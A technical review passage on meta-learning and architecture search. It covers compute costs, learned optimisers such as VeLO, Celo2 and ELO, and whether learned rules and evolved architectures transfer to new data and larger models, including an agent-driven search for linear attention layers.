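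The number of uses needed to offset a search also depends on the size of each use. On the translation task, the Evolved Transformer saved about 36 TPU v2 hours per training run, so it would take about 900 runs to offset a search of 32,600 TPU-hours. A group training only a few translation systems would save far less than that. But Google also used the design in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this one use saved 48 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had emitted.

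Larger savings reduce the number of uses needed to recover the compute spent on a search. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the Evolved Transformer matched the original Transformer's quality at about 1.3 times the speed, and that Primer, a design from a 2021 search, did so at 4.2 times the speed. With the corresponding savings of 23% and 76%, the search of 3,150 GPU-days would need 137 or 42 uses instead of 630, as long as every new use saved as much as the first. The saving can also depend on the chip. The Evolved Transformer cut training time by 23% on TPU v2 chips but by only 9% on P100s.

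For a model with many users, training may take less computation than running the finished model. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80% to 90% of machine learning computation goes into running finished models. If a model uses 10 units of energy for training and 90 for serving users, a change that doubles the training energy and cuts the serving energy by 20% lowers the total from 100 to 92. A search for a faster network can therefore save energy overall, even if the network is trained only once.

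The rule doesn't cover a search that improves accuracy without saving compute. Strubell and colleagues point out that the Evolved Transformer beat the previous record by only 0.1 BLEU, at a cost they estimate at $150,000 or more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra accuracy. One way to estimate that value is to calculate how much more it would cost to reach the same accuracy by enlarging a standard model.

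### Who can afford a search now

An individual with one good GPU can meta-train a small learned optimiser in an afternoon or run a language-model search like Gu and colleagues' in a day. A small laboratory can afford AgentNAS, which cost an average of $58 per task and at most about $102, although the longest run took six days on eight GPUs. These prices depend on small datasets and on scoring that takes little compute. AgentNAS still uses much more compute than a supernet search. On ten of its tasks it used about 3,400 GPU-hours, while GAEA, a supernet method, used 317 on a faster chip.

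ASI-ARCH's 20,000 GPU-hours would cost $40,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per hour, which a well-funded university group could afford. Only a few companies and institutes can repeat the meta-training of VeLO or the discovery of Disco103. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues worried that such costs would exclude academic researchers, and they recommended shared public computing centres. They estimated that buying the hardware to develop LISA would have cost $145,000 plus electricity, about half the price of on-demand cloud GPUs, and other projects could have used it afterwards.

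In the newest systems, much of the compute has moved from the search to checking the result at full scale. Xu and colleagues used about half of ASI-ARCH's 20,000 GPU-hours for the 1,773 small experiments, at 5.6 GPU-hours each, and the rest mainly for larger models. If their measured training speeds are for a single GPU, training the five finalists with 1.3 billion weights took about 5,300 GPU-hours in total, as much as 950 small experiments.

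The imbalance is greater for learned optimisers. Huang and colleagues needed less than seven H100 GPU-hours to meta-train each ELO optimiser, and they tested one by training a language model with 1.3 billion weights on 10 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, or 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations here. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 54 hours for this run, and a fair test also needs runs with Adam and other optimisers. A group may therefore have enough compute to produce a learned optimiser but not to show that it works on large models.

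## Testing a learned learning rule outside its training tasks

A learned rule can suit its training tasks exactly and still diverge on a slightly different one, as the learning rate in the earlier quadratic example did on a steeper curve. New tasks can differ from the training tasks in data, type, model size and training length, and a rule that handles one of these changes may fail with another. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) report several failures of VeLO, the learned optimiser they developed. In their work on ELO, Huang and colleagues report a different failure.

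| What changes | Typical failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Overfitting: the training loss falls, but results on held-out data are poor | Learned optimisers overfit ImageNet under the data augmentation that suited AdamW, a common version of Adam (Huang and colleagues) |
| Kind of task | Stagnation: progress stops early | In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated robot trained with VeLO only stood still (Metz and colleagues) |
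| Model size | Instability or divergence: the loss jumps or grows | VeLO was unstable on a language model with 8 billion weights (Metz and colleagues) |
| Training length | Late deterioration: a longer run ends with a worse result | On a chemistry task, VeLO worked well for up to about 150,000 steps and got worse from 200,000 (Metz and colleagues) |

Divergence and stagnation are visible in the training loss, but overfitting only shows up on data the model has not trained on. Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to explain. If a rule goes straight from small image classifiers to a large language model, the data, the task, the number of weights and the number of steps all change together. Success would be impressive, but any of these four changes could cause a failure.

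### Few-shot learning and the reuse of features

In few-shot learning, each new task has only a few labelled examples. MAML's learned starting weights did well on such tasks, perhaps because they let the whole network change quickly, or because they already contained features, such as detectors for shapes and textures, that suited the new task without much change.

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, distinguished between these explanations by training a network with MAML on MiniImagenet in the usual way, then freezing some layers while it adapted to new tasks. With five images per class, accuracy was 63.1% when every layer could adapt and 61.0% when only the last layer could. With one image per class, the figures were 46.9% and 46.3%. The last layer has to adapt because the same output unit may mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next. The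 earlier layers barely changed even when they were allowed to adapt.

The same researchers then removed the inner loop from every layer except the last, during both meta-training and testing. This simpler method, called ANIL, reached 61.5% with five images and 46.7% with one. It made each training iteration 1.7 times faster on average.

MAML therefore mostly reuses features on these benchmarks. That is enough for new classes from the same collection of photographs, but the features may not fit other kinds of images. A method called BOIL does the opposite of ANIL by adapting the earlier layers and leaving the last one fixed. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL did better than both MAML and ANIL when the test images came from a different dataset than the training images. This suggests that reusing features is less likely to be enough the more a new task differs from the old ones.

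Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests learned learning rules on a much wider range of images than earlier benchmarks did. It combines ten image collections, including photographs, sketches and handwritten characters, and reserves two entirely for testing. No method was best on every collection. Meta-training on more varied images helped with some collections, such as the sketches, but not all. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on each new task was also a strong competitor. Good results on new MiniImagenet classes were therefore weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of images.

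### When a meta-learner ignores the examples

A meta-learner can also do well in training without learning to adapt. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorisation problem. In their main example, each task is to work out how far an object has turned from its standard position, which differs between objects. The few training images in a task reveal that position. But if meta-training uses a small number of objects, the network can recognise each object in the test image and remember its standard position. It can then do the task without the training images, but it fails on a new object.

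Formally, complete memorisation means that

$$I(\hat y;\,D\mid x,\,\omega)=0,$$

where ŷ is the prediction, D the task's training examples, x the test input and ω the meta-parameters. I is mutual information, which measures how much D reveals about ŷ when x and ω are already known. A tester can look for the problem by giving the system the training examples from another task. If its predictions do not change, it is not using them.

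Memorisation differs from ordinary overfitting because the system may still handle new images of the objects it trained on. The validation set therefore has to contain new objects to reveal the problem.

In image classification, the usual way to stop a network from memorising its training tasks is to shuffle the labels. If each task has five classes and assigns their labels at random, a network that ignores the task's training examples gets only about 20% right, so it has to learn to use them. Shuffling does not work where the labels have a fixed meaning. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medicines from a patient's symptoms and past responses to treatment. Nobody can assign medicines to symptoms at random, so the system may memorise the patients it trained on and ignore a new patient's medical history.

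Their own remedy adds a penalty for information stored in the meta-parameters:

$$\text{average task loss}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,r(\omega)\big).$$

Here q is a probability distribution over the meta-parameters after training, r is a fixed reference distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Memorising every training object takes more information than learning to infer an object's standard position from examples, so the penalty favours adaptation. Yin and colleagues report large improvements on tasks where standard methods sometimes did little better than chance.

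### VeLO: more tasks and far more compute

Transfer is harder for learned optimisers because the same rule has to work for thousands of steps on models of any shape. Metz and colleagues tried to solve this by scaling up meta-training. They meta-trained their optimiser, VeLO, on randomly generated tasks that included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) and other learned optimisers. This took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

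For each block of weights in the model, such as one layer's weight matrix, VeLO gives a recurrent network summary information, including the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. The recurrent network outputs the weights of a tiny second network, which computes the update for each weight in the block. The recurrent network is larger but runs only once per block, so it adds little computation. Because VeLO uses the fraction completed, the user has to specify the length of the run in advance.

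The team tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that resembled its training tasks. It needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and less than a quarter as many on about half. On more than 85% of the tasks, VeLO also beat a version of Adam tuned with 1,000 trials. It transferred well to some unfamiliar models, such as networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

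The learned optimiser's performance relative to hand-written ones declined on models above about 500 million weights. Only a few of the models in its training tasks were even 5% of that size. Many runs on a language model with 100 million weights also diverged because the values inside the network kept growing. Adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, fixed this but gave the user a setting to tune.

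VeLO also did poorly when continuing a finished run, since its meta-training had always started from random weights. Of four ways to continue training, tested on 620 tasks, simply carrying on gave the worst final loss in 52% of cases. The loss also jumped immediately when VeLO took over a model partly trained by another optimiser, which matters for anyone who wants to fine-tune an existing model.

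### The independent test of VeLO

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO on four standard training problems from the MLCommons benchmark: classifying images (ImageNet), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), predicting molecular properties (OGBG) and predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo). They compared VeLO with five hand-written optimisers, all with default settings.

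Rezk and colleagues found that the run length the user gives VeLO at the start is an important setting. With a shorter length, VeLO learns faster but may end at a worse result. VeLO reached the target training performance only on OGBG when they specified the full time budget, and only on Criteo when they specified 75% of it.

VeLO also did not consistently produce better results. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest loss in two of eight comparisons, which were training loss on OGBG and validation loss on ImageNet. It clearly overfitted on OGBG, where its validation loss was the highest of the six optimisers. On ImageNet, its training loss was higher than Adam's, at 0.105 compared with 0.047.

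The benchmark gives a speed score of 1 to an optimiser that always reaches the target fastest. VeLO scored 0.19 for training performance by clock time, and Adam scored 1.00. For validation performance, however, VeLO scored 0.71, and the best hand-written optimiser scored 0.49. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO may have benefited from minimising the training loss less thoroughly on jobs where the models overfit. Its steps also took longer on some jobs, so it completed fewer steps in the same time, which has a similar effect to stopping early.

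These results contradict the claim that VeLO needs no tuning and is generally faster than Adam. But four jobs are a small sample, and VeLO may still be useful, especially for validation performance. The two teams' results also differ on individual jobs. OGBG was the only one of six jobs in the original MLCommons test where VeLO failed to match tuned Adam on training loss, but the only one of four in the independent test where VeLO had the lowest training loss. The original test used Adam with 20 random settings, while the independent one used more optimisers without tuning, so the choice of baseline and settings can change the result for a particular job.

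VeLO's inconsistent transfer also weakens the economic case for it, because its clearest savings were on tasks similar to its training tasks.

### What Celo2 changed

In February 2026, Moudgil and colleagues reported that VeLO had failed to generalise to models with more than 600 million weights. They meta-trained their own optimiser, Celo2, for 4.5 GPU-hours on images of 8 × 8 pixels, then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Three design choices help explain how Celo2 could train a model that large after so little meta-training.

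The first is a normalised output. For each weight matrix, Celo2 divides the proposed update by its root-mean-square size:

$$\Delta\leftarrow\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(\Delta^2)}}.$$

Suppose the small network outputs 3 and −4 for two weights. After the division, the updates are about 0.85 and −1.13. If the network outputs 300 and −400 on an unfamiliar model, the updates are the same. The updates can still point in a poor direction, but a very large output can no longer make the model diverge.

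Celo2 also leaves the step size to the user. A suitable step size depends heavily on the model, so a rule that learns it from tiny classifiers is likely to get it wrong for other models. The best learning rate for Celo2 was 0.000464 for a language model with 30 million weights and 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion. A rule that learned the first value as a constant would take steps 23 times too large on the bigger model.

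The remaining change is to orthogonalise the updates to weight matrices. Celo2 takes this from Muon, a hand-written optimiser from 2024. An update to a matrix usually changes the layer strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest, and orthogonalisation makes these strengths roughly equal. It does so by first dividing the matrix X by its overall size and then repeating the following step five times:

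$$X\leftarrow 3.4445\,X-4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X+2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X.$$

If an update has strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions, the division turns them into about 1 and 0.01, and after five repetitions both are about 0.70. The normalisation then sets the overall size. The balance between strong and weak directions depends on the particular model and data. Orthogonalisation removes much of that dependence, which should help transfer, and it prevents a few strong directions from dominating training.

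Moudgil and colleagues tested several design choices by training a language model with 30 million weights. With Celo2-base, the version without orthogonalisation, the model reached a validation loss of 3.812. The table shows the loss after they changed one part of Celo2-base at a time.

| Change to Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.812 |
| Raw output instead of normalised output | 3.961 |
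| Normalisation added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| A second output that scales each update | 3.900 |
| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Task augmentation had the largest effect. It randomly rescales the weights of the small models during meta-training, which exposes the rule to gradients of very different sizes. In a separate test on a model with 124 million weights, orthogonalisation improved the results further, especially when meta-training had included it.

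Celo2 reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW and VeLO when training a model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than those in meta-training. The data and task were also new. On ImageNet, Celo2 trained an image transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. This comparison is limited because every optimiser started to overfit at about 66% test accuracy. On three Atari games, Celo2 performed about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stagnated at much lower scores.

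### ELO: practising the later parts of training

Later in 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced ELO, which puts more of the meta-training computation into the later stages of training, where a learned optimiser is more likely to fail.

The resume buffer holds a saved state from an earlier run. After each run, ELO finds the step with the lowest loss, which is the point just before the model diverged or stopped improving, and saves everything needed to continue from there. The next run starts from the saved state with 80% probability and from random weights otherwise. If that run gets further, its best state goes into the buffer. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but a chain of runs can be much longer. When Huang and colleagues raised the probability from 10% to 90%, the latest step that training reached rose from 5,153 to 91,221.

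Used alone, the buffer made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimiser cannot yet cope with these difficult states. ELO therefore adds expert supervision from a hand-written optimiser. At each step, both optimisers propose new weights for the model, and ELO mixes them:

$$\theta_{n+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{\text{expert}}_{n+1}+\alpha\,\theta^{\text{learned}}_{n+1}.$$

The value of α rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training, so the expert has full control at the start and none at the end. The outer objective changes in the same proportion, from imitating the expert to lowering the model's loss. The imitation part compares the two updates:

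$$L^{\text{imitate}}=0.7\,(1-\cos\phi)+0.3\,\big|\,\lVert\Delta^{\text{expert}}\rVert-\lVert\Delta^{\text{learned}}\rVert\,\big|,$$

where φ is the angle between the updates. Suppose the expert's update is (0.3, 0.4). A learned update of (0.4, 0.3) has the right length and a slightly different direction, which gives an imitation loss of 0.028. An update of (0.6, 0.8) has the right direction but twice the length, and its loss is 0.15. Since imitation fades out, the learned optimiser can eventually do better than its expert.

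ELO improved Celo2 in every reported comparison. On GPT-2 language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, ELO-Celo2 reached a lower validation loss than tuned AdamW and Muon. At 1.3 billion weights it beat AdamW, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones.

The wins over Muon on the smaller models are also weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because both models influenced the optimiser's design. The team chose the buffer probability of 80% based on results from the GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, and chose the expert based on results from the one with 30 million. Muon won on the largest model, which is the cleaner test.

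The results on images are more encouraging:

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Vision transformer on ImageNet | Vision transformer on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% | 61.30% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% | 62.76% |
| ELO-Celo2 | 76.11% | 76.42% | 63.89% |

ImageNet-V2 is a separate set of test photographs, so the advantage carried over to new data. But the learned optimisers needed stronger data augmentation to achieve these results. They did best when training applied six random changes to each image, and they overfit with four, the number that worked best for AdamW. AdamW got worse with six. Using the same augmentation for every optimiser would have favoured one side, so Huang and colleagues tuned it separately for each.

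### How much of the transfer is learned?

Many of the parts that help these optimisers transfer are hand-designed. In Celo2's language-model tests, the user chose the learning rate, a fixed schedule lowered it over time, and ordinary Adam trained the embeddings, which turn words into numbers. Normalisation and orthogonalisation are also fixed formulas.

One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalises the output of its learned network instead of momentum, so comparing the two isolates the learned part. On the GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, this version ended with a validation loss of 3.35588 and Muon with 3.35636. The standard version of Celo2 ended slightly worse than Muon, at 3.36785. Moudgil and colleagues point out that both versions had a lower loss than Muon for most of the run. Still, the final difference of 0.0005 between Muon and the first version suggests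 that the hand-written parts account for almost all of the performance in this test.

ELO provides better evidence that meta-training itself matters. Huang and colleagues also applied it to a simpler optimiser, a small network whose updates were neither normalised nor orthogonalised. This optimiser trained a vision transformer to 32.10% accuracy on ImageNet after standard meta-training and 75.15% after ELO, which was higher than AdamW's accuracy. The optimiser's architecture was the same in both cases. The result still depended partly on hand-written knowledge, because the optimiser had started by imitating Adam.

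Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restrict the learned part further. Their optimiser stores averages of past gradients and learns only how to combine them. For each group of up to 256 weights, the update is

$$\Delta\theta=-\sum_h \alpha_h S_h,$$

where S_h is the average gradient over one stretch of past steps and α_h is the coefficient that a small network assigns to it. The stretches double in length, from 1 step to 2, 4 and so on. Six of them cover 63 steps, and 17 cover 131,071, so the same network can use a much longer history without new training.

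Meta-training used runs of 160 steps on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each, and took 0.87 GPU-hours. The optimiser then trained a small BERT language model for 100,000 steps. With a longer history than in meta-training, it reached a validation loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam. With the original 63-step history, the loss was 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's. The advantage over Adam on this run therefore depended on extending the history, which the hand-designed way of storing gradients made possible.

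The size of the improvement is uncertain because Choi and colleagues ran Adam only with default settings. In these results, their optimiser also used Adam for the embeddings and the output layer. On a small GPT model, it lowered the loss from 4.268 to 4.250. However, in a speed test that applied the learned rule to all the weights, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam. Running Adam for more steps in the same time might remove the advantage.

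### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem appears to rule out a general-purpose learned optimiser. They proved that any two search methods that never test the same input twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values.

For example, suppose there are three possible settings, A, B and C, and each has a loss of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible tasks. Whichever setting a method tries first, it finds a loss of 0 in four of them. If it tries two different settings, it finds a loss of 0 in six of the eight. This is true even if it uses the first result to choose the second setting, because the first result is no guide to the losses of the other two.

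The result changes if the tasks have a pattern. Suppose the loss never increases from A to B to C. Only four tasks remain, with losses of 111, 110, 100 and 000. Trying C first succeeds in three of them, and trying A first succeeds in one. A meta-learner could learn from examples to try C first. But if the loss never decreases from A to B to C, that rule succeeds in one task out of four, and trying A first succeeds in three.

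The theorem therefore rules out an optimiser that is better on every conceivable task, but it allows a learned optimiser to beat Adam on the tasks people care about, because these share a lot of structure. For example, a small change to a network's weights usually changes its loss only slightly, whereas most functions in the theorem's average have no such regularity. The theorem applies equally to Adam and Muon, which also work well only because real training tasks have something in common.

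The theorem also doesn't explain VeLO's failures on large models. It doesn't establish how similar two tasks must be for a rule to transfer between them, or whether small image classifiers have enough in common with large language models. Answering those questions requires experiments. A claim that an optimiser is "general-purpose" is therefore meaningful only with a description of the tasks, model sizes and training lengths it covers.

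## Testing an evolved architecture on other data and at larger sizes

When the task changes, ordinary training gives an architecture new weights for the new data, which is one advantage it has over a learned optimiser such as VeLO. But the architecture keeps the structure that the search chose for one dataset, one model size and one score.

A search space built for photographs may lack the operations needed for heart recordings or fluid simulations. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, or may make its training diverge. A search that ranks candidates by a single score will accept a design that improves that score even if it is worse on every other measure.

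### Data unlike photographs

*NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) collects ten tasks to test whether search methods work outside the image datasets researchers developed them on. One is the familiar CIFAR-100. The others include muscle signals, sounds, DNA and fluid flow, with between about 1,000 and a million examples each. The main comparison was with a Wide ResNet, a standard human-designed image network, trained with default settings and no search. The table gives errors on six of the tasks. GAEA is a supernet method that searches the DARTS space, and the expert designs are networks that specialists built for each task.

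| Task | Wide ResNet | GAEA | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 23.35% | 24.02% | 19.39% |
| Spherical (photographs projected onto a sphere) | 85.77% | 48.23% | 67.41% |
| Satellite (land cover over time) | 15.49% | 12.51% | 19.80% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 6.78% | 17.67% | 8.73% |
| FSD50K (sounds, where 1 is the worst score) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
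| Darcy Flow (relative error) | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

GAEA had the best median rank of the general-purpose methods. But its error on NinaPro was 2.6 times that of the fixed network, and it failed almost completely on FSD50K. Someone with a single new dataset could not have predicted whether GAEA would work well on it. For users with little computing time, Tu and colleagues recommend the Wide ResNet over DenseNAS, the lighter search method they tested.

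The search space explains part of this. On Darcy Flow, the expert design uses operations that the DARTS space doesn't contain. But TE-NAS, a training-free method, found a network in the DARTS space with an error of 0.012, so GAEA's search also contributed. On tasks with one-dimensional data, AMBER did better than GAEA despite using an older search algorithm, because its search space included wider filters.

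Tu and colleagues also trained all 15,625 architectures of NAS-Bench-201 on NinaPro and Darcy Flow. The rankings agree closely from one image dataset to another, but the CIFAR-100 ranking was uncorrelated with the ranking on either new task. They trained each architecture only once on these small datasets, so luck probably adds to the disagreement. But the most useful operations also differed between the tasks, and luck should affect that comparison less because it pools many architectures.

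Because NAS-Bench-360 is public, researchers can tune later methods to it. *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (Geada, Towers and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition, Unseen NAS, that prevented this. Participants received a few datasets for developing their search programs, which the organisers then ran on datasets they had kept secret. In AddNIST, one of the competition's datasets, each image contains three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, and the class depends on their sum. Some programs failed on Chesseract, a dataset of chess positions, because its inputs have 12 channels and the programmers had assumed 1 or 3, as in ordinary images.

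Geada and colleagues report that architecture search found the best network on seven of the eight datasets, but that count excludes their own random-search baseline. In the DARTS space, random search beat both more elaborate methods on three datasets and tied with the better one on a fourth. Random search in another space reached 68.83% on Chesseract, almost six points above the best competition entry, but only 24.76% on CIFARTile, where guessing gives 25%.

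The same experiments included MnasNet, a finished network that reinforcement learning had designed for mobile phones. Geada and colleagues trained it on all eight datasets alongside six human-designed networks. AlexNet, a human design from 2012, beat it on every dataset. This isn't a fair ranking, because MnasNet trades some accuracy for speed and nobody tuned the training settings for any network. But it does show that success on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to performance on these tasks. Building a new search space for each dataset may work better, since AgentNAS, which does this, later did well on tasks from the two collections.

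### Transformer modifications in other codebases

Designs can also fail to carry over when the kind of data stays the same. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and compared them with a baseline of 223 million weights. They used the same training settings for almost all the changes and repeated a shortened training run five times to measure how much results varied by chance.

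Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mainly small changes, such as a new activation function, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that came from the codebase the team used. The Evolved Transformer was one of several larger redesigns that generally did poorly. Mistakes in rebuilding the designs could have caused some of these failures, so Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

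A year later, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one can change with size.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They tested each change in a language model with 1.2 billion weights, trained on 23 billion tokens, and averaged the model's accuracy over 12 tests. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.21 points, and six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that. But 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success, and only two gains remained significant after a correction for this. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves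 some of the layers that rescale the network's values, gained 0.7.

Even this result may overstate the evidence, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. A test comparing three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, or about 0.10 after the same correction.

At 3 billion weights, HybridNorm diverged with all three seeds. Seven other promising changes still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed. Softpick fell from first to sixth of the seven, and a combination that had been sixth came first. All seven comparisons use the same baseline run, so an unusually poor baseline run would have inflated every gain.

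Some of the failures showed up much more in accuracy than in loss. With sigmoid attention, which lets a model attend more to one word without attending less to others, the 1.2-billion-weight model's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every design, so some changes may have failed because the settings weren't tuned for them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that poor tuning is the main reason small models give misleading results. In their experiments, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would therefore find such a setting about 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. If two small architectures are compared with four attempts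 each, the result may mostly reflect which one happened to get better settings.

Lourie and colleagues tuned their models thoroughly and found that, as models grow, rescaling values before each layer works better than rescaling them after it. This fits HybridNorm's failure, since that design rescales after some of its layers. However, their method assumes that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the result for sigmoid attention.

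### The search that produced Context-First DeltaNet

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tested a machine-designed layer at two sizes. In the October 2026 study, 16 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, looked for improvements to Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human-designed form of linear attention. Each agent started with a document of about 2,000 words on one field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms, and kept private notes. The search had 80 iterations, each with up to six steps:

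1. A selection rule picks an agent, favouring those whose designs have recently improved on the best so far and those with few turns.
2. The agent studies the earlier results, proposes a change and names a result that would count against it.
3. Two reviewers, also language-model agents, check the mathematics, the computation and the novelty.
4. The proposing agent revises the design to answer their criticisms.
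5. Another agent writes the code, and the system trains the model from scratch at about 150 million weights. A training step may take at most 1.2 times as long as GDN2's.
6. The proposing agent records what it has learned in its own notes and in a shared record.

The score for each candidate combines three measurements:

$$U=\tfrac13\left(\frac{L_0-L}{s_L}+\frac{Q-Q_0}{s_Q}+\frac{R-R_0}{s_R}\right).$$

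L is the language-modelling loss, Q is the accuracy on common-sense questions, and R is the accuracy at retrieving facts from a text. L₀, Q₀ and R₀ are GDN2's results, and the three values of s put the measurements on a common scale. All candidates trained with the same amount of computation, so a design whose layer needed more computation trained on less text.

The search trained and scored 63 candidates. The best, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), came in iteration 68 with a score of 1.04. Three variants of the search found weaker designs, with best scores of 0.54 without the specialist documents, 0.56 without private notes and 0.76 when the agents simply took turns. Each variant ran only once, so these differences could partly be luck.

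GDN2 stores the text it has read in a matrix S, which learns to return a token's value v when given its key k. CFDN adds a vector c that contributes the same amount whatever the key. In simplified form, the prediction is

$$\hat v=c+Sk.$$

CFDN corrects the vector first and leaves the remaining error to the matrix. Suppose the correct value is 1, the vector contributes 0.2 and the matrix contributes 0.3, so the error is 0.5. If the vector's update removes half of that error, the vector's contribution rises to 0.45, which leaves 0.25 for the matrix to correct.

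Liu and colleagues then trained CFDN and GDN2 at 1.3 billion weights, on about 87 billion tokens each:

| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
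| Synthetic retrieval | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieval from real documents | – | – | 32.52% | 33.41% |

The averages combine very different results on individual tests. At 1.3 billion weights, CFDN beat GDN2 on six of the 14 synthetic retrieval tests, lost on six and tied on two. Without its largest win, its average would be about two points below GDN2's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accounts for 0.8 of the 1.9 points gained on common-sense questions.

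The retrieval score used in the search also overstated the improvement. To save time, the search tested models by giving them the first piece of each answer and, at every later step, the correct text so far. On this measure, CFDN raised accuracy from 28.91% to 50.00%, but the gain was only four points when the models wrote the answers themselves. On the simplest retrieval task with texts of 4,096 tokens, CFDN scored 98% during the search and 1% in the full evaluation, where GDN2 scored 19%.

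A separate search used language-modelling loss alone. At 150 million weights, its best design had a LAMBADA perplexity of 46.40, below CFDN's 52.33, but it did worse than CFDN on WikiText, common-sense questions (42.25%) and synthetic retrieval (26.73%). Liu and colleagues conclude that gains from searching on loss alone may not extend to other abilities. However, they ran only one search per objective, and BoolQ again accounts for most of the drop in common-sense accuracy relative to GDN2. They also didn't train this design at 1.3 billion weights, so it's unknown whether these results hold at that size.

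### What one larger run can show

CFDN trained stably at 1.3 billion weights, more than eight times the size used in the search, and still did better than GDN2 on average. Because this was a new training run, the first result is less likely to have come only from picking the luckiest of 63 candidates.

CFDN's perplexity advantage shrank from 3.1% to 1.9% on WikiText and from 4.4% to 1.6% on LAMBADA as model size increased. With only one seed at each size, these results can't establish a trend or show whether the advantage would level off or disappear in a model with 10 billion weights.

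The run also doesn't show that the search picked the right candidate, because Liu and colleagues enlarged only one, and rankings at a small size may not hold at a larger one. On common-sense questions, their human-designed baselines ranked GDN2 first, Gated DeltaNet second and Kimi Delta Attention third at 150 million weights, but the order was reversed at 1.3 billion. All the baselines use linear attention, so the comparison doesn't show how CFDN would do against a standard transformer.

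### Has search found new building blocks?

The 2025 textbook chapter *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* argues that search has fine-tuned the parts people designed, such as convolutions, attention layers and recurrent units, but has not produced anything as fundamental.

CFDN is a good test of this view because the agents could change what the layer stores and how it updates and reads its memory. The first agent added a vector to GDN2's matrix, following a published design called Parallax. Others changed how the memory represents keys and how large each correction should be. Another version updated the matrix before the vector. This improved perplexity but worsened the other two measurements, so an agent reversed the order. The final design combines known parts with a new rule for the order in which the layer updates the vector and the matrix.

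Liu and colleagues describe earlier linear attention designs as changing one or two choices each, so CFDN is comparable to an ordinary advance by human researchers and much smaller than the invention of attention. ASI-ARCH's designs are also variations on DeltaNet.

The best evidence that a part found by search can keep working comes from a single activation function, ReLU², found by the search that produced Primer. It outputs zero for negative inputs and the square of positive ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it gained 0.5 points at 1.2 billion weights, which was not significant after statistical correction, and 0.9 points at 3 billion.

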